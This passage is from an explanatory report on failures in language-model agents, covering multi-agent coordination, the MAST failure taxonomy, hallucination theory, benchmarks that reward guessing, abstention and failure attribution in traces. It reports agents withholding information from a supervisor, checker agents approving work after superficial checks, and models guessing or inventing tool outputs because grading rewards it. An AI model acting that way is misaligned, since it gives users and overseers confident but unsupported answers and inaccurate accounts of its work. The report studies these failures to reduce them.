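| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than a single agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The results in the last two rows of the table are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

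Financial analysis gained most from using several agents because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. Crafting an item, by contrast, is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. In one example, a team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The teams' messages also used part of the same budget, which left less for the task.

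Teams also tended to lose their advantage where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues used such patterns to build a formula that picks the best arrangement for 87% of configurations not used to fit it. It did worse on three newer models. For web research, it predicted that the hybrid team would be best with each model, and was wrong for all three.

They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures create, not of how many more mistakes a team makes. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification is only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. For example, a single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average and an independent team 63.0%, which is 1.18 times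 as often. The larger figures also didn't help predict success once the formula included other measures of coordination.

The rate at which agents left out something established earlier in the run is more useful for understanding ungrounded outputs. It was 15.8% to 25.2% with a single agent, 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. An orchestrator that receives every agent's findings can restore a fact that one of them missed.

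These budgets were small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and larger teams can succeed on suitable tasks. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. A formal proof suits a team unusually well because it splits into smaller results that a computer can check individually. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that current agents cooperate efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with defined inputs and outputs. They still have trouble dealing with one another as peers.

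### Is a coordination failure a design fault?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong inside such teams. Six experts read 150 traces from five frameworks and recorded the failures they found, without a list prepared in advance. Three annotators then labelled sample traces and refined the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its kappa with the human experts was 0.77, and it found 77% of the failures they had marked.

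The resulting classification, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages below are shares of all the failures found, so they don't show how many runs failed.

| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
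| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
| Checking the task | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

In one case of withheld information, an agent responsible for a phone service had information about the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervisor. The supervisor saw only that the login had failed, so it kept trying.

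Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from the design of the team and that better models alone won't remove them. Their main evidence is that they improved results without changing the model. ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, originally completed 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). Clearer roles, including a rule that only senior agents could end a discussion, raised this to 11 (34.4%). A new arrangement, which repeated the work until the agent acting as chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews, raised it to 13 (40.6%). With so few tasks, chance could explain much of the gain. On HumanEval, a programming test that ChatDev already did well on, the new arrangement raised the score only from 89.6% to 91.5%.

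They also tried two repairs on a team of agents that solves maths problems. A better prompt raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4 and by almost five points with GPT-4o. Dividing the work among three specialised agents also raised accuracy by almost five points with GPT-4o, but it made no significant difference with GPT-4.

The repairs show that changing the design can prevent some failures, but changing the model might have prevented the same ones. Another part of the study offers a way to test this, because it ran both Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and the smaller CodeLlama 7B in ChatDev and in MetaGPT, another framework that imitates a software company. The table shows how many of 100 runs had each failure.

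| Failure | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recognising when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Repeating steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Drifting off the task | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Losing the conversation history | 1 | 0 | 46 | 23 |

Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT nearly eliminated Qwen's trouble with stopping, but CodeLlama still had it in most runs. In ChatDev, using Qwen, the stronger model, barely helped with stopping. It did, however, greatly reduce task drift and lost history, even though MAST classifies lost history as a system design failure. The stronger model was enough to reduce these two failures in either design, while stopping improved substantially only when the stronger model was combined with the better design.

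In a more recent test, reported in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) applied MAST to 310 traces from one agent, built with Codex, that diagnosed computer outages using three different models. Failed runs averaged 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini 3 Flash, 4.7 with Kimi K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent lost its conversation history in none of the Gemini runs, 7% of the Kimi runs and 24% of the GPT-OSS runs. The agent's design was the same each time, so a stronger model can indeed cope where a weaker one fails.

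The names of MAST's groups therefore describe a failure without establishing its cause. "Acting against its own reasoning" is the largest part of the group on misalignment between agents, yet it can happen to an agent working alone. On the other hand, the missing tables were still a design fault even though Opus succeeded at Funnel. A developer could have fixed it for both models by correcting the instructions.

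### Checking agents

A common fix is to add an agent that checks the other agents' work. Like a later agent in a chain, a checker can catch an error only if it has the knowledge, document or test result to recognise it. If the scaffold cuts off the pharmacist's guideline before the dosing table and gives the shortened version to both the assistant and a checker, the checker will find nothing that contradicts "250 mg twice a day". To catch the error, it would need to open the original guideline and look for the table.

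A checker can be much less useful when it lacks the same information as the assistant it checks. In a hypothetical example, an assistant gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and a checker catches 80% of the errors it has the information to detect. If it has the information to detect all 10, two wrong answers remain. But if five of the errors occur because the scaffold cut the same document for both agents, the checker misses those five and one of the others, so six remain. Two copies of the same model may also misread a table in the same way, even when both have the whole table.

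Checkers can also test the wrong thing. Cemri and colleagues found that many checkers performed only superficial checks despite instructions to be thorough. In one case, ChatDev's review stages approved a chess program because the code compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

Sebin and colleagues found that wrong verification was the strongest predictor of failure across their three models. Gemini 3 Flash often identified the right signals but stopped before confirming them. Sebin and colleagues recommend that the scaffold require evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before it lets the agent finish. For the pharmacist's assistant, the scaffold could require the exact table row that supports the dose and use ordinary software to confirm that the row appears in the guideline. This would catch an invented row, but a person or another model would still have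 to check that a real row applied to the right patient.

### Deciding when to stop

A message without a tool call usually ends the run, so an agent can stop by accident. If the assistant writes "The dose is probably 250 mg twice a day; I will now check the appendix" but doesn't include the call, the pharmacist receives an unchecked guess. Current models can still stop early, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice on turns that end before the work is done.

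An agent can also continue for too long. Hugging Face reports that on ITBench-AA, a test in which agents look for the causes of computer outages, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated too much tended to report symptoms as causes. A longer search turns up more abnormal readings, and the model can mistake any of them for the cause. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemini would have done better if the scaffold had stopped it sooner.

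Catovic recommends software that detects repeated calls, as do Sebin and colleagues. A simple ban on repetition would cause new errors, because an agent may need to query the same measurement several times to see whether a repair has worked. More than 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs on outages included repeated steps. A better detector would compare the results as well as the calls. If the same query returns the same 20 rows for the third time, the scaffold could add a message explaining that the tool returns only previews. If the scaffold instead ended the run and required an answer, the model would have only those 20 rows and would be more likely to treat them as complete.

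## Why a model states what it does not know

A model may write an unsupported dose even when it has the whole dosing table in its context and permission to answer "not stated". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace such statements to the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to some false statements even if the collection contains no errors, and that post-training leaves many of them in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

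### Generating is harder than checking

Someone who could write every true sentence and no false ones could also tell true sentences from false ones, by rejecting any they would never write. Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to base models. A base model gives every text a probability, so it can be used as a checker that accepts texts above a probability threshold and rejects the rest. If this checker makes many mistakes, the model must also generate errors.

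They imagine a test in which half the examples come from the source of the training data, which they assume is free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. The checker's results on this test put a floor under the model's error rate:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test examples that the checker labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
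- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, counting only plausible ones. The checker's threshold is 1/|E|.
- **δ** (delta) is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source of the training data.

The floor comes from the two kinds of mistake the checker can make. It accepts an error when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates an accepted error more than twice as often as it appears in the test. The checker can also reject valid texts, which happens when the model gives each of them a low probability. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as the training source does. There are few valid texts and each of these is rare, so they account for only a little of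 the model's low-probability output, and the rest must be errors.

Suppose someone asks a base model for a stranger's birthday, and the training data contains no clue to it. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 plausible answers, of which 364 are wrong. The model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the checker rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

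The bound depends heavily on δ, which measures miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, so its δ is large and the bound no longer implies a minimum error rate. Post-training can also raise δ. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. The bound therefore explains where false statements come from, but it doesn't give the error rate of a finished product.

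### Facts that appear once

The argument gives a more specific prediction for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training data contains ten statements of people's birthdays, with four about one celebrity, four about another, and one about each of two private individuals. The singleton rate is the share of statements about people who appear only once, which here is two in ten, or 20%.

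If one of the ten statements is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that its subject doesn't appear in the other nine. By the same logic, about 20% of future birthday statements from this source will be about people who don't appear in the training data. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated base model imitates the source, so about 20% of its birthday statements will also be about such people, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

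Ten statements are far too few for a guarantee. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 19% with a billion.

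A country's capital appears many times in any large collection, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero and the bound does not imply any errors. Models rarely get capitals wrong. In the pharmacist's case, the antibiotic's ordinary dose may appear on hundreds of pages, but its dose for severe kidney disease may appear in only one table. A base model would be much more likely to invent the dose for kidney disease.

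Models have often invented publications, although authors list the same paper on web pages, CVs and reference lists, which by this reasoning should prevent such errors. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but it shows that rare facts don't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues attribute other errors to models that represent a problem badly. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives words in chunks of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's reasoning model spelled the word out and reached the right answer, 1. Base models can also copy errors from their training data, but the bound doesn't cover these because it assumes the data has no errors.

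### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. The second half of the argument is that developers choose between models using tests that discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, compared with zero for an abstention.

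Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they checked give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' messages on a ten-point scale, and an abstention may score lower under its instructions than a fairly helpful reply with factual errors.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect on two OpenAI models that answered the short factual questions of SimpleQA. The last row follows from the others:

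| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is c − (1−c) × t/(1−t). This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering is expected to score better than "I don't know".

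At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.75 it costs 3. (The 2025 paper misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) The table gives the expected score for answering:

| Chance of being right | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2, so abstain | −1.4, so abstain |
| 60% | +0.2, so answer | −0.6, so abstain |
| 80% | +0.6, so answer | +0.2, so answer |

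A model that is 60% sure of a dose should therefore answer under one rule and abstain under the other. No single threshold suits every use, so they want the question to state which one applies. A quiz player loses little by guessing at 60%, but a pharmacist would probably want a threshold well above 75%.

To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention scoring, this method reduced errors but also reduced the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61% and Grok's from 49% to 36%.

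When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. Part of that improvement came from changing the method so that, when wrong answers carried no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers and didn't abstain. Without the method, the models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four finished below zero, so they would have scored higher by writing "I don't know" to every question.

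The argument proves that guessing maximises a certain kind of score, but neither paper measures how much developers rely on such scores when deciding what to release. GPT-5-mini is some evidence against a strong effect, since OpenAI released it even though it abstains often and scores lower on accuracy than an older model. Some newer measures also favour abstention, including the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis publishes.

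The same incentive can arise in a pipeline. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool still gains by guessing when its search fails, if the grader gives no credit for abstaining. A company that tunes its assistant to maximise the share of questions it answers with the correct dose will therefore tend to select prompts and models that guess, even if nobody tells the assistant not to abstain.

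### What the impossibility results prove

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves an earlier version of the result about facts that appear once. It shows that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated model hallucinates arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday, at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear once in the training data. The proof assumes that training documents are independent, that each contains at most one such fact and no falsehoods, and that every statement missing from the data is, on average, equally likely to be true. It also assumes that far more false statements are possible than true ones.

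They warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making a model less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong or to contradict a document it was given. If software or another model can compare each sentence with the document, it can filter out the unsupported ones. The theorem therefore does not imply that the pharmacist's assistant must misread a table in its context.

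Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a broader claim about every model that a computer can run. They define a "ground truth" as a rule that assigns exactly one correct output to each possible input. A model hallucinates if, however much it trains on examples of the rule, it always gets at least one input wrong. Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. In this small invented version, three models answer three yes-or-no questions:

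| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model B | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model C | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Ground truth | No | Yes | No |

The ground truth in the last row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so every model gets at least one question wrong. Xu and colleagues do this for an infinite list of models and questions, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate model. With a small change to the construction, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

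This proves that no model can learn every possible rule from examples. But the proof constructs the rule after the models are fixed, so that they all fail, and it gives no reason to think that drug doses follow such a rule. A guideline contains a finite number of doses, so a lookup table can reproduce them all. The result matters more in practice for problems that take too much computation. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, for example, takes at least 2^n steps, so a model with limited time can't produce the full list when n is large.

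OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of its researchers' argument, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be too limited for most users. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that if a model answers any question outside its training data, there is some possible ground truth under which that answer is wrong. This is true, but users only need the answer to be right in the actual world.

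Errors can be inevitable and still very rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by constructing one ground truth on which every model fails infinitely often, but argues that the probability of such failures can still be tiny. For example, a model that is wrong only on inputs longer than a billion characters fails on infinitely many inputs, but a pharmacist will never type one of them. The argument is mathematically sound, but whether errors are rare in practice depends on what people ask. Questions about unusual patients may make up a much larger share of what a hospital pharmacist looks up than of everything on the web.

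A pipeline also contains more than the bare model in the theorem. Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with outside knowledge, because a database or search engine supplies information about the ground truth that the training examples didn't. A model, its scaffold and a fixed database can be treated as one larger program, which the diagonal argument also defeats, but again only with a ground truth constructed for that purpose. If the database holds the real guideline, the program can look up the real dose. The errors that remain with search switched on, like those in HALLUHARD, are failures of searching and reading that the theorem doesn't predict.

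### When no answer is available

None of these theorems is about questions that lack an available answer, although people often confuse the two issues. Suppose 10 of every 100 questions to the pharmacist's assistant concern patients for whom no recommended dose exists. Even a perfect model can give a correct dose for only 90, so OpenAI is right that accuracy will never reach 100%. But the model can avoid unsupported statements by answering "not stated" to the other 10, so this limit on accuracy doesn't make hallucination unavoidable.

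Sometimes an answer exists, but the person asking has left out part of what it depends on. *AbstentionBench* gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A larger model or a longer search can't supply the weight, but the owner can. If the question is instead about a dose that appears once in the training data, a search may find the page. The model needs to abstain, ask or search, depending on the case, and it doesn't have to guess in any of them.

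### Obscure items and invented ones

Saying that a model can abstain assumes that it can detect when it lacks an answer. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, separate from the main HALLUHARD benchmark. For art and research, they used the same question templates for obscure real items and invented ones. The obscure items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. They also asked about extremely obscure or invented facts in geography, history and science.

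Models abstained more often on the invented artworks and papers than on the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real one has left a few. Those few traces give a guess some chance of being right, so the usual grading rewards guessing. Fan and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals or training data, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits the grading argument well.

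A test that uses only invented items can also overestimate how reliably a model states that it does not know something. The pharmacist's assistant might reliably answer that it does not recognise a made-up antibiotic, yet still guess the dose of a real one for a patient with poor kidney function if that drug rarely appeared in its training data.

### Training for reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers train them to do this partly by rewarding correct final answers on mathematics and programming problems. Several studies have found that this training makes models abstain less, even though working through a problem might be expected to reveal that something is missing.

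*AbstentionBench* has over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some are maths and science problems from which the researchers removed everything except the final question. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on questions that called for it. They abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects in which they had the most training. Letting them reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable problems but generally reduced abstention further.

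The reasoning often included doubts about the question but still ended in a definite answer. The researchers also tested models saved at successive stages of post-training and found that the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. This result would follow from the grading argument if that stage gives no reward for "I don't know". A small judge model labelled the replies, with 88% accuracy on a human-checked sample, so the figures are approximate.

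Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, looked at a fault that matters more directly for agents. They wrote questions that a model can answer only with a particular tool, such as what time it is now in Park Forest Village, and then withheld the tool. In one test, the model had no tools at all, and it failed if it invented a tool and its output. In another, it had an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, and it failed if it used that tool or made up a better one. They then trained the small model Qwen2.5 7B to use tools, either with or without a written reasoning step:

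| Further training | Failed with no tool | Failed with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before tool use | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The data, reward and settings were the same in both kinds of training, so Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely associated with the increase. Another possible explanation is that the model that reasoned, which learned the task much better, also learned to call a tool whatever the question. But failures also rose when they trained the model only on school maths problems, which involve no tools. The model's ability to follow instructions barely changed, so a general decline doesn't explain the rise either.

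The effect was much weaker in the newer Qwen3 models, which have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off. With no tool available, reasoning raised the failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4% in the 8B model and from 5.1% to 8.8% in the 32B model. If each test used all 296 questions, the 8B model's increase amounts to about four answers, which could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool available, its rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%, a change too large to dismiss. The results support the claim that some kinds of training carry a real risk, but not that reasoning always leads a model to invent tools.

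Later work has mostly confirmed that reasoning models abstain too little. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but often fail to abstain when it can't. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven reasoning models and found that they tended to abstain less well than their non-reasoning versions. The reasoning models identified the missing information early, but then reasoned for at least as long as they did on answerable questions. Rewarding shorter reasoning in training improved abstention, perhaps because it left the models less room to keep reasoning after they noticed that information was missing.

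Fan and colleagues found that the effect of reasoning on abstention depends on the model. On their short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more when it reasoned, especially about obscure items, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. The researchers suggest that more effective reasoning makes a model better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. The experiment can't rule out that the two companies' training also rewarded abstention differently.

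Findings also differ on whether a model must lose some ability when it learns to abstain. Yin and colleagues found that prompts reduced tool invention only slightly, and that training a model to prefer honest replies reduced it more but made the model noticeably worse at its tasks. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found no such loss when it trained two models on questions with a missing premise and then tested them on 450 hard maths problems. With eight attempts at each problem, Qwen3 solved 86.89% of the set at least once, up from 86.44% before the training, and DeepSeek solved 77.78%, up from 76.67%. Those gains amount to two and five problems, so the training probably made no difference to ability. It did make the reasoning more concise, with less unproductive second-guessing. A maths test can't show whether the models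 remained as willing to use the right tool when they had it, which is the ability an agent would most need to keep.

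## Methods for finding which part caused an error

A developer who finds the wrong dose in the pharmacist's answer has to decide whether to change the prompt, the search, the scaffold or the model. The developer can start with the failed run, find the step that went wrong, correct it and run the rest again. But some causes, such as a standing instruction or a limit on document length, never appear as a step. To find those, the developer has to run the pipeline on many tasks and change one part at a time.

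### Asking a model to read the trace

Traces are long, so researchers often ask a language model to read them and name the step that caused the failure. The model can receive the whole trace at once, or one step at a time until it reaches a step that looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues introduced both methods in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed traces in which people marked the step that caused the failure. The 126 short traces average about 9 steps, and the 58 long ones average about 29.

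*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods along with its own, AgentScope. AgentScope first turns the trace into a graph that records the purpose, action and result of each step. It then checks separately for ten kinds of failure, such as a repeated loop or an action that doesn't match its stated purpose. Finally, a model picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave the same task to five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, using ordinary prompts. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right step.

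| Method | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole trace at once | 14.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 23.0% | 15.5% |
| AgentScope with GPT-4o | 31.7% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.1, one step at a time | 26.2% | 20.7% |
| AgentScope with GPT-5.1 | 25.4% | 22.4% |
| Five newer models, prompted | 43–52% | 25–39% |

AgentScope clearly helped GPT-4o but made almost no difference to GPT-5.1. Its best result on short traces was 38.1%, with DeepSeek-V3.2. The newer models did better with a plain prompt, but their percentages suggest that the test set had only 28 long traces. If so, the gap between 25% and 39% is four traces, which is weak evidence about which model is best.

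Bi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 77.8%, but this counts any answer within three steps of the faulty one as correct. If a trace has nine steps and each is equally likely to be faulty, always answering "step five" would also score 77.8%, because seven of the nine steps are within three steps of it.

Liu, Yang and colleagues found similar accuracy on AgentHallu, where 443 of the 693 traces end in a plausible but wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best when given the whole trace at once, naming the right step 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when given one step at a time, but it used more than three times as many tokens. Five commercial models averaged 54.9% on reasoning errors and only 11.6% on tool-use errors. This may be partly because some tool-use errors are calls the agent failed to make, so no step in the trace looks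 wrong. The benchmark is harder than a random sample of failures, because the researchers removed every trace on which four judge models fully agreed.

Some apparent mistakes in attribution are disagreements about which step to blame. AgentHallu's annotators initially chose the same step in only 77.9% of cases. Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one.

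To get traces with a known cause, Bi and colleagues took successful runs, inserted one failure into each and kept 303 in which the failure ruined the result. AgentScope identified the faulty step in 28% to 35% of these traces, compared with 1% to 18% for plain prompting. The inserted failures came from the ten kinds that AgentScope checks for, which probably helped it. But GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 identified only 2% to 4% of the faulty steps when given the same list in a single prompt.

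### What models encode about the faulty step

Zheng, Wu and colleagues asked whether models lack the information to find the faulty step or have it but fail to use it in their answers. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe on them, which is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The step with the highest total is the probe's prediction.

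They did this for seven small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. On short traces, the probes identified the right step 36.5% to 47.6% of the time, compared with 11% to 24% for the same models using the best of three prompts. On long traces, the probes were right 18% to 29% of the time and the best prompts 4% to 18%.

This comparison favours the probes because, unlike the prompted models, they learned from labelled traces. A probe could learn that mistakes tend to occur early, or that a certain agent makes most of them, without detecting anything wrong in the step itself. The probe for the smallest model, which has only half a billion parameters, still reached 36.5%, which is a reason to suspect such shortcuts. A probe given only each step's position and agent name would show how much they explain.

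A second experiment is better evidence that the models can use the information. The researchers identified parts of the network that focus on the faulty step and strengthened their influence on the parts that write the answer. This raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short traces from 14.3% to 30.2%. They needed labelled traces to find these parts, but not to diagnose new failures. Nobody has shown that large models have the same gap, and their prompted answers were already about as accurate as the small models' probes.

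### Correcting a step and running it again

At these accuracies, a model's judgment about which step was faulty is a suggestion to test. The most direct test is replay, in which the developer restores the run to the suspected step, replaces that step with a correct version and lets the pipeline continue. If the wrong answer usually disappears, the step contributed to it.

The developer should do this several times and also replay the run with the step unchanged. In this invented example, the assistant wrote a plan, searched for the drug's "adult dose", found only the summary page, and saved "250 mg twice a day" in a note. The table shows how many of ten replays ended in a wrong dose.

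| Step | Left as it was | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan doesn't mention kidney disease | 7 | 6 |
| The search asks only for the "adult dose" | 8 | 1 |
| The note gives the dose as "twice a day" | 10 | 0 |

Correcting the plan, which looks careless, makes almost no difference, probably because the model can still see the pharmacist's question. Correcting the search prevents most of the errors. Correcting the note prevents all of them, but only because the corrected note contains the answer. AgentHallu chooses the earliest step whose correction leads to the right answer, so it would select the search.

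A developer who replayed the run only once could easily have blamed the plan, since four of the ten replays with a corrected plan gave the right dose. Mixed results like these are common. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran one programming agent repeatedly on 500 tasks. They estimate that in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks would have both a success and a failure.

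Few benchmarks use replay so far. AgentHallu defines the faulty step by replay, but its labels come from people who judged what a correction would have done, with help from solutions drafted by language models. Its accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with those judgements. Bi and colleagues used replay the opposite way, by inserting failures into successful runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues also cite DoVer, which tests a suspected cause by intervening in the run.

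Before a replay, the developer has to restore everything the agent could have changed, including files and databases. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so replay works best in a test copy of the environment. The developer must also avoid giving away the answer in the correction. For example, the developer could change the search to "dose in severe kidney disease", but not to "250 mg once a day".

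To test a standing instruction, the scaffold or the model, the developer has to change that part and rerun the whole task several times. The comparison should include many tasks, because one task may be unusual and a change that fixes it may cause errors elsewhere.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

Suppose a company tests two models in two scaffolds on the same questions and measures the share of claims that are unsupported. These figures are invented:

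| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Model B | 12% | 14% | 13% |
| Average | 21% | 17% | 19% |

If the company had tested only model A in scaffold 1 and model B in scaffold 2, it would have seen rates of 30% and 14% but could not have told how much of the gap came from the model. With all four combinations, it can compare the models within each scaffold and the scaffolds with each model.

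Researchers often summarise such a table by calculating how much of the variation comes from each part. The calculation starts with the distance of each rate from the overall average of 19. The distances are 11, 1, 7 and 5 points, and their squares add up to 196. That total divides into three parts:

- **Model:** The models' averages are each 6 points from 19. Over four cells, that gives 4 × 6² = 144, or about 73% of the total.
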